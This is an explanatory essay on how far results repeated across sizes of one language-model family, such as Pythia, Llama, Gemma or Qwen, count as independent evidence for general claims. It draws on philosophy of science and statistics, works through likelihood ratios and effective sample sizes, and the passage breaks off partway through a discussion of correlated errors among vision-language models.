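# Do different sizes of one model family count as independent evidence?

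## Seeds, sizes, families and architectures

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text, called a corpus, to predict how a text continues. Almost all current models are transformers, in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. Developers usually release models in families that share a design and training recipe and differ mainly in their number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Researchers who find something in one model commonly repeat the work on a few others before stating it as a general fact, and those others are often different sizes of the same family. How much the repetition proves depends on what the models share and which general claim the researchers are making.

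*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. It compares circuits in three sizes of Pythia (160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion). A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as recalling a stored fact. Venkatesh traced circuits by ablation, switching off a component and measuring what the model could no longer do, and concluded "across three circuit types and six models" that the type of attention predicts a circuit's concentration better than parameter count does.

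The right count here depends on the claim. One could count six tests, or two, since every Pythia model has one type of attention and every Qwen2.5 model has the other. One could also count a single comparison, Pythia against Qwen2.5. That comparison is rather untidy because, as Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in training data, training recipe and tokenizer (the program that splits text into the word-pieces, or tokens, that a model reads).

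### How two models can differ

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture A, its initial parameters θ (the values before training, which are normally random) and its training dataset D. Two instances are different models if they differ in any of the three.

The definition needs two small additions. A has to include both the network's computational design (which operations it performs, and in what order) and its dimensions (how many layers, how wide, how many attention heads), which can vary separately. The training recipe (the learning rate, the quantity that training minimises, and so on) has no axis of its own, though Trott allows for further axes. With those additions, we can roughly order the usual differences between two models from smallest to largest.

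| Two models may be | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| checkpoints of one run | how far training has gone | Pythia-1.4B at step 1,000 and at step 143,000 |
| seeds | initial parameters, make-up of the training batches | two of the ten runs of Pythia-410M |
| sizes | layers, width, heads, initial parameters | Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B |
| generations | corpus, recipe, details of the design | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B |
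| families | developer, corpus, tokenizer, code, recipe, often the design | Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| architectures | the computational design | one 9B network with standard attention, one with grouped attention |

The order is only rough. Two architectures can occur inside one family, and two families can share an architecture.

Checkpoints are snapshots of a network's weights saved during training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, or 2,464 sets of weights from 16 training runs. A result that holds at a hundred checkpoints from one run is still evidence about only one network. It can show when a mechanism forms in that network, but not that a second network would form it.

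A seed is the number that starts the random number generator. To test its effect, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, in *PolyPythias*, using the original hyperparameters, code and corpus. Each new run had its own initial parameters and its own batches, the groups of text sequences that a network processes in one training step. The code shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so the sequences themselves differ between runs, not only their order.

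Van der Wal and colleagues did not go above 410 million parameters because it would have taken too much compute, and most developers release only one run per size. When a family has one run per size, any two sizes also differ in seed, so we can't separate the effect of size from the effect of seed using the released models alone.

### What the members of a family share

Models in a family usually share a corpus, a tokenizer, a codebase and a training recipe. They differ in depth and width. Their initial weights also differ, because a network with wider layers has larger weight matrices and can't start from the same set of values.

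Pythia is the cleanest case because Biderman and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI built it for this sort of comparison. They trained every size on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of English-language datasets. Every size also used the same training library, a tokenizer trained on the Pile, and batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. To keep the sizes consistent, they used this large batch even for the small models, against the usual advice. They also ran the attention and feedforward parts of each layer in parallel at every size, although developers do not generally recommend this below 6 billion parameters.

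Even so, Pythia models of different sizes differ in more than parameter count. From the 70-million model to the 12-billion model, the number of layers rises from 6 to 36 and the width from 512 to 5,120, while the learning rate falls about eightfold. Depth doesn't rise steadily with size. The 1-billion model has only 16 layers, compared with 24 in the 410-million model, but it is wider. The range of sizes is also larger than the names suggest, because a large share of a small model's parameters is in the tables that translate tokens into vectors and back. Without those tables, which Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out for most analyses, the "70M" model has about 19 million parameters and the "12B" model about 11.3 billion, a ratio of roughly 600 instead of 170.

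Biderman and colleagues trained all eight sizes again on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The two models of each size have the same design and dimensions but different training text, which allows a comparison that is rarely possible with commercial families.

If a mechanism appears in all eight sizes of the original suite, it isn't specific to one depth or width. It could still result from the Pile, its tokenizer or the order of the text, since these were the same for every size.

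### Small models made from large ones

With Pythia, one can at least assume that each size started from random weights and learned only from text. The same is true of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) chose it to compare sizes in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* because Meta had trained the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models separately, from scratch, on the same two-trillion-token corpus. They avoided later Llama releases because, they argue, mixing models from several sub-versions would have introduced differences in data and training protocol as well as size.

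Developers have found cheaper ways to make a small model than training it from scratch. In pruning, they remove parts of a large trained network. In distillation, a small network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Both methods create lineage, meaning that one model's weights or training signal come from another model.

Meta used both pruning and distillation for the small text models announced in *Llama 3.2* (2024). It pruned Llama 3.1 8B in a single step to make the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models, then trained them with the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets for each token. In Trott's definition, θ is no longer random, because it consists of the weights left after pruning a trained sibling, and the training signal no longer comes only from the corpus. A researcher who tests Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B has three sizes, but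 two of them are pruned and retrained versions of the third.

The larger Llama 3.2 models, which accept images, are even closer to their ancestors. Meta built them by attaching an image encoder to existing Llama 3.1 text models, and left the language-model weights unchanged while training the attachment. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when the 90-billion-parameter vision model and the 70-billion-parameter text model both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. For most purposes the two are the same model, though their different names and parameter counts obscure this.

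Google's Gemma 2 mixes methods within one family. In *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma team at Google DeepMind describe training the 27-billion model from scratch and the 2- and 9-billion models by distillation. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving high probability to the one token that came next in the text. The Gemma team instead had the student minimise

−Σ P_T(x | c) · log P_S(x | c),

where c is the preceding text, P_T and P_S are the probabilities that teacher and student give to a candidate token x, and the sum runs over candidate tokens. The student thus learns from the teacher's whole distribution, including its opinion of all the tokens that did not come next. The team do not identify the teacher outright, though a remark about "our target distillation from 27B to 9B" points to the largest sibling in at least one case.

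The amount of training text also varied, from 2 trillion tokens for the smallest model to 8 trillion for the middle one and 13 trillion for the largest. A trend across the three sizes of Gemma 2 could therefore come from size, the amount of data or the training method. The method alone made a clear difference when the Gemma team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens both ways. Its average over three benchmarks was 60.3 from scratch and 67.7 with a teacher. The versions tuned for conversation raise a further problem, because the team averaged the weights of several models trained with different settings, so each version does not correspond to a single training run.

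For Qwen3, the answer depends on whether a study uses the pretrained models or the finished assistants. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that all sizes shared the same collection of about 36 trillion tokens in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. To turn the pretrained models into assistants, the Qwen team trained the smaller ones by what it calls strong-to-weak distillation from larger ones. It used the same approach for the lightweight image-and-text models in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). By the team's account, then, a study of the pretrained Qwen3 models looks much like a study of Llama 2, while a study of the assistants includes small models that learned their behaviour from larger ones. Readers can't tell which versions were studied if the methods section lists only "Qwen3, four sizes".

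### Where one family ends and another begins

Successive generations under one brand name are a middle case. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the Qwen team doubled the amount of training text, went from 29 languages to 119 and made two adjustments to the attention mechanism, so the generations differ in more than size. But Qwen3 also builds on Qwen2.5, partly through its training data. The team used a Qwen2.5 vision model to extract text from PDF-like documents and Qwen2.5 itself to clean up the result, and had Qwen2.5 models write trillions more tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. Behaviors could carry over from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 this way even if no weights were copied. It seems safest to treat generations as separate families when comparing recipes, but as related when counting independent evidence.

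Developers also reuse each other's architectures. TinyLlama-1.1B has the architecture of Meta's Llama models, but its developers trained it from scratch on a different corpus, SlimPajama. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) pairs it with Llama 3.2 1B to test whether lineage has a detectable effect, because the two models are similar in size and design but differ in origin. By the definition used here, TinyLlama is a separate family despite its name, because its developer, data and training recipe are not Meta's.

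Two developers with different designs may also train on the same text. Biderman and colleagues chose the Pile for Pythia partly because it was already widely used, and they list GPT-J, Meta's OPT and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG among the models trained on it. A result that appears in both Pythia and OPT therefore holds across two developers, but it could still depend on the Pile.

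### Several meanings of "architecture"

Researchers mean different things when they say a result holds "across architectures". Trott calls Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M "four model architectures", but elsewhere in the same paper describes them as sizes of "the same underlying architecture". Biderman and colleagues list GPT-Neo 1.3B and OPT-1.3B as having the same architecture as Pythia-1.4B. They evidently mean the same dimensions, since they also note that Pythia's parallel layers differ from OPT's design.

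Kim and colleagues use "architecture" to mean the base architecture that the model-sharing site Hugging Face records for each model, and they count it separately from the company that made the model. The Qwen team uses the word for, among other things, the difference between dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. Rai and colleagues follow that usage when they set aside Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Both models use 17 billion parameters at a time, and their totals differ only because they have different numbers of experts.

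Venkatesh means the type of attention. An attention head uses three matrices. The query and key matrices together determine how much weight the current token gives to each earlier one, and the value matrix determines what information passes along. In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, each head has its own three matrices. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads, so seven query heads share each pair.

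From here on, architecture means the computational design of a network, such as its type of attention or whether its layers are dense or mixture-of-experts. Differences in parameter count, and the changes in depth and width that come with them, count as differences in size. By these definitions, Pythia has one architecture and eight or more sizes, Qwen3 has two architectures, and the six models in Venkatesh's study have two. Developers can vary architecture while holding nearly everything else fixed. The Gemma team, for example, trained a 9-billion-parameter model once with multi-head and once with grouped-query attention, and the averages over four benchmarks were 50.3 and 50.8. Such pairs are expensive to train and developers seldom release them, so most comparisons of architecture in the literature compare families, which also differ in other ways.

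### Four kinds of claim

What a further model adds depends on the claim it is meant to support, and four kinds of claim are easy to run together.

- Some model does X. One sound experiment on one instance establishes this, and other models are beside the point. A claim that a language model can contain a certain circuit is of this kind.
- This family does X. The claim covers every size the developer released and, strictly, every seed the recipe might have used. Testing further sizes bears on it directly.
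- X changes with size. Here the sizes are the data points, and the researcher needs several of them, with as little as possible changing besides size. Pythia serves well for this. Gemma 2 serves badly, for the reasons given above.
- Transformers in general do X. Further sizes of one family help only a little, because whatever the family has in common goes along with every one of them. The claim needs models that differ in corpus, recipe and design.

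How much evidence Venkatesh's six models provide depends on the claim. There are three relevant data points for the claim that circuits in Qwen2.5 stay concentrated as the models grow. Any one of the six models would be enough to show that a certain pattern occurs in some model. For the title's claim that architecture matters more than scale, the different sizes help to show how much scale matters within each family, but the comparison of architectures rests on one pair of families. Venkatesh acknowledges this and writes that isolating the effect of architecture would take matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

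Interpretability researchers have a particular reason to want the most general kind of claim. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, who studied image classifiers, proposed that different networks trained on similar problems come to contain similar features and circuits. They called this the universality hypothesis. In a passage that Trott quotes, they wrote that if the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in every new model. If the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over from one model to the next and others have to be learned again.

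A mechanism that recurs in three sizes of one family is consistent with all of these possibilities, including the one in which universality is mostly false, because the shared corpus and training recipe alone might produce the recurrence. Trott raises another problem, which remains whichever existing families a researcher chooses. Downloadable models exist because a company or research group had a use for them, so they are not a random sample of the transformers that could have been built. Claims about "transformers in general" are about that larger population.

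## When a second model is independent evidence

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in one small model and then in two larger models of the same family. The argument against counting the larger models as further evidence about transformers in general has three premises.

1. A second result gives independent support to a general claim only if its sources of error are separate from those of the first result.
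2. Members of a model family share training data, a tokenizer and a training recipe.
3. When models share these things, their agreement may come from what they share and not from anything true of transformers in general.

If all three premises hold, agreement between sizes of one family gives the general claim no independent support. That conclusion is too strong, though there is a lot of truth in the argument. The main problem is the first premise, because "independent" has several meanings and the most natural ones don't match how scientists use repeated results.

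### What "independent" could mean

Two results are statistically independent when learning one doesn't change the probability of the other, so that P(R₁ and R₂) = P(R₁) × P(R₂). Results that support the same general claim are rarely independent in this sense. For example, someone who finds a circuit in Pythia and takes it as a sign that transformers tend to have such circuits should be more confident of finding it in Qwen2.5.

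Philosophers of science have debated this problem in biological modeling. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins asked how to tell whether a result from a simplified model depends on the model's essentials or on its simplifications. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify differently. If they agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Philosophers call this check robustness analysis. Orzack and Sober objected in 1993 that models chosen to share an assumption are not independent. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, recounts the exchange and accepts their objection, but concludes that statistical independence was the wrong requirement.

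The philosopher William Wimsatt required only that the methods' failures be independent, meaning that learning that one method has misled us doesn't change the probability that another has. This is in effect the first premise above. If each of n methods misleads us with probability p₀, then under this condition all of them do with probability p₀ⁿ. Three methods that each mislead us one time in five would all mislead us less than one time in a hundred. If they all fail for the same reason, that probability stays at one in five.

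A related notion is independence given the hypothesis, which means that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result doesn't change the probability of the other. Different sizes of one model family fail this condition when the hypothesis is false. If a circuit found in Pythia-160M is not general to transformers, something else produced it, quite possibly the model's training data, the Pile. Pythia-1.4B was also trained on the Pile, so finding the circuit in the smaller model makes it more likely to be in the larger one, even though the general claim is false.

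Scale variants seem to fail these tests, but Schupbach replies that some of the best-known successes of robustness analysis fail them too. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of *Clarkia pulchella* jostling about in water. He suspected that their unusual size and shape caused the motion, so he tried pollen from other plants, which moved in the same way. To test whether a vital force in living matter was responsible, he tried powdered minerals, and they moved too. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. Physicists eventually took all this as support for Einstein's 1905 explanation that the molecules of the liquid cause the motion. Yet any two of these experiments had nearly everything in common, so a flaw in the way Brown suspended his particles would have spoiled both the pollen and the mineral tests.

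On Schupbach's account, the experiments were useful because each one differed from the earlier ones in a respect that mattered to some rival explanation. A new test adds evidence if the favoured hypothesis would explain well why the effect appears there, while a rival not yet ruled out would explain well why it did not. Overall similarity between the tests doesn't matter. Trying pollens other than *Clarkia pulchella* was worthwhile because it ruled out the shape of the first grains as the cause, though it could not rule out the vital force, which all pollens might share. In much the same way, testing another size of Pythia can rule out explanations specific to the first size, but not those that both sizes might share.

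### A worked example

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 4.5 multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 4.5.

Suppose a researcher has found an effect in one small model. Under the general hypothesis, any model shows the effect with probability 0.9, allowing for failed experiments and exceptions. A rival hypothesis is that the effect is an artefact of the training corpus, so other sizes in the same family also show it with probability 0.9, but models trained on other text show it with probability only 0.2. Finding the effect in another size then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.9 = 1 and is no evidence against the rival, while finding it in a family trained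 on other text has a ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in favour of the general hypothesis.

Now suppose the rival hypothesis is that only small models show the effect. Finding the effect in a larger model from the same family gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5 against this hypothesis, while finding it in a small model from another family gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way. So the usual advice to test another family could lead a researcher to choose the wrong model.

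Other rival hypotheses are that the effect might be a quirk of one training run or that the method of analysis might have produced it. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) applies Levins's idea to the second possibility. It recommends that researchers compare several methods of explaining a system's output, because any one explanation may reflect the method and not the system. The table gives the ratio in favour of the general hypothesis for each rival, using 0.9 where the rival predicts the effect and 0.2 where it doesn't.

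| The effect also appears in | Rival: quirk of one run | Rival: only small models | Rival: artefact of the corpus | Rival: artefact of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| another seed of the same size | 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a larger sibling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| a small model, other family and corpus | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| a large model, other family and corpus | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| the first model, studied by another method | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |

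A larger sibling also has its own initial parameters, so it tests two rivals at once, and the original argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. But additional siblings soon stop helping. Suppose that after the first result the researcher gives one-third probability each to the general hypothesis, the corpus rival and the small-model rival. Finding the effect in one larger sibling changes these to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Finding it in five larger siblings nearly eliminates the small-model rival and leaves the other two at about 0.5 each, and no number of further siblings can raise the general hypothesis above 0.5. Finding the effect in one large model from another family, trained on other text, would instead have raised the general hypothesis from 0.33 to 0.69.

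The large outsider looks like the best choice, but only if it shows the effect. If it doesn't, the general hypothesis falls to about 0.06 and the two rival explanations, size and corpus, stay tied at 0.47 each, because the outsider differs from the first model in both. The same failure in a larger sibling would have been evidence that the effect depends on size.

The ratio of 4.5 against the rival explanation based on the corpus also holds only if the model from outside the family was trained on different text. For OPT, which shares training data from the Pile with Pythia, the ratio would be closer to 1.

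Schupbach shows that the gain in confidence from eliminating a rival depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier results, so the researcher can't work out that gain from these ratios alone. If the corpus rival and the general hypothesis start out equally probable, a ratio of 4.5 raises the probability of the general hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.82. If the corpus rival starts at 0.02, the same ratio raises the general hypothesis only from 0.98 to about 0.995. The third premise therefore requires some reason to take seriously the possibility that agreement on the effect in question comes from shared data.

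### The case for testing other sizes

Some researchers rate agreement across sizes much more highly. *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, an unsigned page from a framework for validating claims about circuits, calls it "the strongest form of generalization". The page sets out a test on three sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI family, with 117, 345 and 774 million parameters. The researcher searches for the circuit separately in each. Larger models have more layers and heads, so the researcher can't look for the same head in the same place. Instead, components match if they have the same role at a similar relative depth, for example heads that copy a name into the answer and sit 60–80% of the way through the network. If C₁ and C₂ are the circuits in the smaller and larger model, and φ is the matching, then

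overlap = |φ(C₁) ∩ C₂| / |C₂|.

An overlap above 70% counts as a sign that the circuit doesn't depend on scale. Between 40% and 70%, the core of the mechanism carries over and the rest varies. Below 30%, the circuit is probably an artefact of size. The test also requires the matched components to account for the model's behaviour about equally well on the same prompts.

The page gives two rival explanations for the result, that it is an artefact of one model's size or "a contingent training outcome", and other sizes do test both. But all three sizes of GPT-2 learned from the same text with the same tokenizer, so their agreement can't be the strongest form of generalisation. They would be just as likely to agree if the result came from the training text, so the likelihood ratio against that explanation remains 1.

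Even against the other rival explanations, the test provides weaker evidence the more loosely it matches components. If unrelated circuits would meet the 70% threshold six times in ten, a pass has a likelihood ratio of at most 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

The page also gives a reason to count other sizes as evidence: if a method finds similar circuits at three sizes without retuning, it is probably not just fitting the peculiarities of one network. This is partly right, and it shows that the last column of the table is a little too simple. Agreement across sizes is evidence that the method isn't returning noise, since noise would differ each time, but it doesn't rule out a built-in bias, which would produce the same mistake at every size.

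### Random errors and shared biases

Philosophers have worked out the difference between these two kinds of error in some detail. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) compared two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two independent instruments. In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability whether or not the hypothesis is true. They found, surprisingly, that the two reports from one instrument sometimes confirm the hypothesis more strongly.

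In one of their cases, the hypothesis starts at 0.5. It predicts something that happens with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Each instrument has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one reports at random, giving a positive report with probability 0.2. Two positive reports from the same instrument raise the hypothesis to 0.80, while one from each of two instruments raises it to 0.77. An unreliable instrument that seldom gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so the second report raises the probability that the instrument is reliable. Two instruments give more support only when 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is less than 1, where r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive report.

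If the model family is treated as the instrument, this result would favour testing siblings only if an unreliable source gave a fresh random answer each time. A corpus artefact would tend to produce the same wrong answer every time. In *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013), Claveau dropped the assumption of random answers and modelled an unreliable source as biased in a fixed direction. Claveau and Grenier later extended the analysis in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. With their formula and the numbers above, two positive reports from one source raise the probability of the hypothesis to only 0.65, the same as a single report would, while reports from two independent sources still raise it to 0.77. They prove that, in this setting and other things being equal, sources with fully independent reliability always support the hypothesis more than sources with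 fully shared reliability.

How much evidence a second model from the same family adds therefore depends on the type of error in question. Chance effects of a single training run and measurement noise should vary between models, so repeated agreement makes them unlikely explanations for a result. A bias from the shared corpus or tokenizer does not vary in this way, so agreement is not evidence against it.

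Real cases usually fall between full sharing and full independence, and the theory gives no simple rule for them. Claveau found that more independence can again mean less confirmation in these cases, but only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier then found exceptions even among sources that were probably reliable, and they regard the preference for varied evidence as at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, allow a biased source to report against its bias some of the time. In their model, the choice between repeating a study and varying it depends only on how well biased and unbiased studies separate true hypotheses from false ones, not on how likely the bias is.

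A shared corpus probably works more like this last kind of bias, making some behaviours more likely without guaranteeing them. So a model from another family is not necessarily better evidence than another sibling, though it usually is when the corpus is the main suspected cause of the behaviour.

### When every model has read the same text

The second premise is true of most families, but models from different families also share a good deal. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, argues that no two language models are really independent. Developers train them on similar data, such as the web archive Common Crawl. Newer models also learn from text that older models generated, partly because developers include it deliberately and partly because they can't easily filter it out.

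Milička thinks this matters little for claims that at least one model can do something, but matters so much for general claims about language models that those claims may have to be proven "rationally rather than empirically".

In the worked example, Milička's worry corresponds to the rival hypothesis that the effect comes from text nearly all developers use. Under that hypothesis, models from other families also show the effect with probability 0.9, so every available model has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only a model trained on quite different text could test it. Milička is right about this rival, but a model from another family can still test others, by showing that an effect doesn't depend on one tokenizer, one learning rate or one type of attention. Partial dependence between models makes a further model less informative but still useful, and researchers can measure how strong that dependence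 is.

Proof by reasoning works best for properties that follow from a model's design. Milička mentions that models whose tokenizers merge letters into larger units struggle to count letters, and he warns against extending this to future models that split text differently. For most circuits, nobody can yet deduce from the design whether training will produce them. If a finding might depend on the training corpus, it is more practical to train the same design on different text, as Biderman and colleagues did on a small scale when they removed near-duplicates from the Pile.

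### Climate models and related languages

Climate scientists often trust a projection more when several related models agree on it. Schupbach cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles whose authors relied on such agreement. Whether agreement should increase their trust is contested, as Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) explain in *Robustness analysis*.

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) discusses an example from the philosopher Eric Winsberg. A simulation gives a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) above 2 °C. One can check whether this is an artefact of the simulation's coarse grid by halving the grid spacing. Clouds are too small for the grid, so the simulation approximates them, and one can check that approximation by swapping in another. The finer grid is rather like a larger model from the same family, and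 the new treatment of clouds is more like a model from another family.

Harris objects that the simulations only show what happens in simulations, whereas the hypothesis is about the real climate. The real climate can explain their agreement only if the simulations are also adequate to detect the warming. If two treatments of clouds contradict each other in a way that matters, at most one simulation can be adequate for the right reasons. If the difference doesn't matter, the simulations were bound to agree, and the second adds no evidence. She compares this case to witnesses who have all promised to give the same answer.

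The first step of this objection doesn't carry over to language models, because a circuit in Pythia is part of a real network, not a simulation of something else. Studying it is closer to watching Brown's pollen. Harris's worry does apply when researchers study a small open model to learn about a large closed one, because the small model then stands in for the large one. Llama 3.2's 90-billion-parameter vision model contains the Llama 3.1 text model, so, like the witnesses who must agree, the two provide little independent evidence when tested on text alone.

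Another of Harris's examples shows that agreement can help without eliminating any rival in Schupbach's way. Exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder, and the investigator doesn't know which one. If everyone independently names the same suspect, the real witness has named that suspect too. A researcher who expects next year's models to resemble one of today's families, but can't tell which, is in a similar position. Agreement among many sizes of one family doesn't help this researcher, but agreement across the families does, because it includes whichever family next year's models turn out to resemble.

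Related languages are a closer analogy to model families. Two languages may share a feature because they inherited it, which linguists call Galton's problem. Biologists face the same problem when they compare related species, and linguists have adopted some of their methods. In *Computational Typology*, Jäger (2026) applies these methods to two proposed correlations, one of which is between a language's number of speakers and its number of distinct sounds. Across 1,182 languages, this correlation is 0.39 if every language is treated as independent. Jäger then modelled descent, using a family tree of languages and a separate component for each family. The correlation was 0.58 between families but −0.04 between changes along the branches of the tree, with an interval that included zero. He concludes that population size does not directly affect the number of sounds, and that the pattern probably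 comes from geography and historical accident.

The other correlation is that languages with prefixes tend to have prepositions, while those with suffixes tend to have postpositions, which follow the noun. Across 422 languages, Jäger found that this correlation held both between families (0.73) and in the changes along the branches (0.35).

This gives comparisons within a family a use that the argument against scale variants leaves out. A pattern that appears only between families could come from anything that differs between them. If it also appears within families, where much else is the same, those differences are a less likely explanation. Venkatesh's contrast between types of attention can't be checked this way, because each of his two families has only one type.

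The comparison with languages also has limits. Spanish and Portuguese descend from a common ancestor, but the Pythia models were trained separately on the same text, so there are no branches whose lengths one could estimate. Some models, such as Llama 3.2's small ones, do descend from others, but such models can have several parents, while a family tree gives each member only one. Jäger's models likewise leave out borrowing between neighbouring languages.

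AI researchers can train the same design again with a new seed or corpus, which is an advantage over linguists, who cannot rerun a language's history. But AI researchers usually have far fewer cases. Jäger's full tree covers 3,399 languages, including 84 families with at least four members. Venkatesh's two model families are too few to estimate a correlation between families.

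## How many independent models a set of models is worth

A set of models that partly depend on one another is worth more than one model but less than the same number of independent models. Other fields have long had the same problem. Suppose an ecologist fertilises one pond, leaves another alone and takes fifty water samples from each. The hundred samples come from only two ponds, which probably differed before anyone added fertiliser. Treating repeated measurements of one experimental unit as independent replicates is a mistake that the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named pseudoreplication in 1984.

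*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, repeats Hurlbert's warning for people who evaluate models. If a claim is about models in general, a thousand answers from one model count as one independent case, just as fifty samples from one pond do for a claim about ponds. Several sizes of one family are a less extreme case, because they are separate models with a shared origin.

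Survey statisticians correct for a similar problem. People in the same village tend to resemble each other, so interviewing twenty people in each of fifty villages gives less information about a country than interviewing a thousand people picked at random. Leslie Kish expressed the loss as a design effect,

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1),

where n̄ is the average number of people interviewed per village and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people from the same village. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 1.95 and the thousand interviews are worth about 513.

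### From correlations to an effective number

Kish's formula assumes that the villages are independent. Model families may not be, so the formula needs a second correlation. Suppose a researcher tests N models, in families of m models each, and measures one number for each model, such as the share of a behaviour that a circuit accounts for. Each number has variance σ². The numbers for two models have correlation ρw if the models are from the same family and ρb if they are from different families.

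To get the variance of the average, we add up all the variances and covariances and divide by N². Each model contributes its own variance, σ², a covariance of ρwσ² with each of its m − 1 siblings, and a covariance of ρbσ² with each of the N − m models from other families. So

Var(average) = (σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρw + (N − m)ρb].

The average of n independent models would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

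n_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρw + (N − m)ρb].

When ρb is zero, this equals N divided by Kish's design effect. For families of unequal size, the effective number is N / [1 + (N − 1)r̄], where r̄ is the average correlation over all pairs of models. The table gives the effective number for six models.

| Six models arranged as | ρw = 0.67, ρb = 0.53 | ρw = 0.8, ρb = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| one family of six | 1.4 | 1.2 |
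| two families of three | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| three families of two | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| six families of one | 1.6 | 6.0 |

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured the correlations of 0.67 and 0.53 on questions about images. At those values, replacing one family with six barely helps. Even an unlimited number of families would be worth no more than 1/ρb, or about 1.9 independent models, because averaging can't remove what all the families share. The last column shows invented values for families that have nothing in common, where a second family nearly doubles the effective number.

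So the value of adding a second family depends mostly on ρb, while the value of adding more sizes depends on ρw and falls quickly as sizes are added. A single family can't be worth more than 1/ρw independent models, however many sizes it has. That limit is 1.5 models in the first case and 1.25 in the second.

Correlation within a family makes comparisons between its models more precise, even though it makes their average less precise. The difference between two results has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). At Bugaud's correlations, that is 0.66σ² for models from the same family and 0.94σ² for models from different families. Models from the same family are therefore better for testing whether an effect changes with size, because much of what they share cancels out.

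### Shared errors on images

Bugaud collected answers from 17 vision-language models, which take both images and text, and sorted the models into 8 families. For each pair of models, Bugaud correlated their scores question by question. On the main benchmark, VQAv2, which had 20,001 questions, the average correlation was 0.67 for pairs within a family and 0.53 for pairs from different families. The averages were 0.59 and 0.46 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, and 0.73 and 0.58 on GQA, which tests reasoning about a scene. On all three benchmarks, the average was about 0.14 higher for pairs within a family.

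The models within these families differ in more than size. Ten of the 15 within-family pairs come from Qwen2.5-VL, and three of its five members are fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The two members of the Molmo family are the same 8-billion-parameter model with different prompts. Such pairs should have unusually similar errors. But the InternVL family consists of two generations that scored 77.5% and 60.6% on VQAv2, so they can't have been very similar. The within-family correlation of 0.67 could therefore be higher or lower than the correlation between models that differ only in size.

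Bugaud summarises the dependence with a participation ratio. One can re-express the scores of 17 models as 17 uncorrelated components, each with a variance called an eigenvalue, λ. The participation ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

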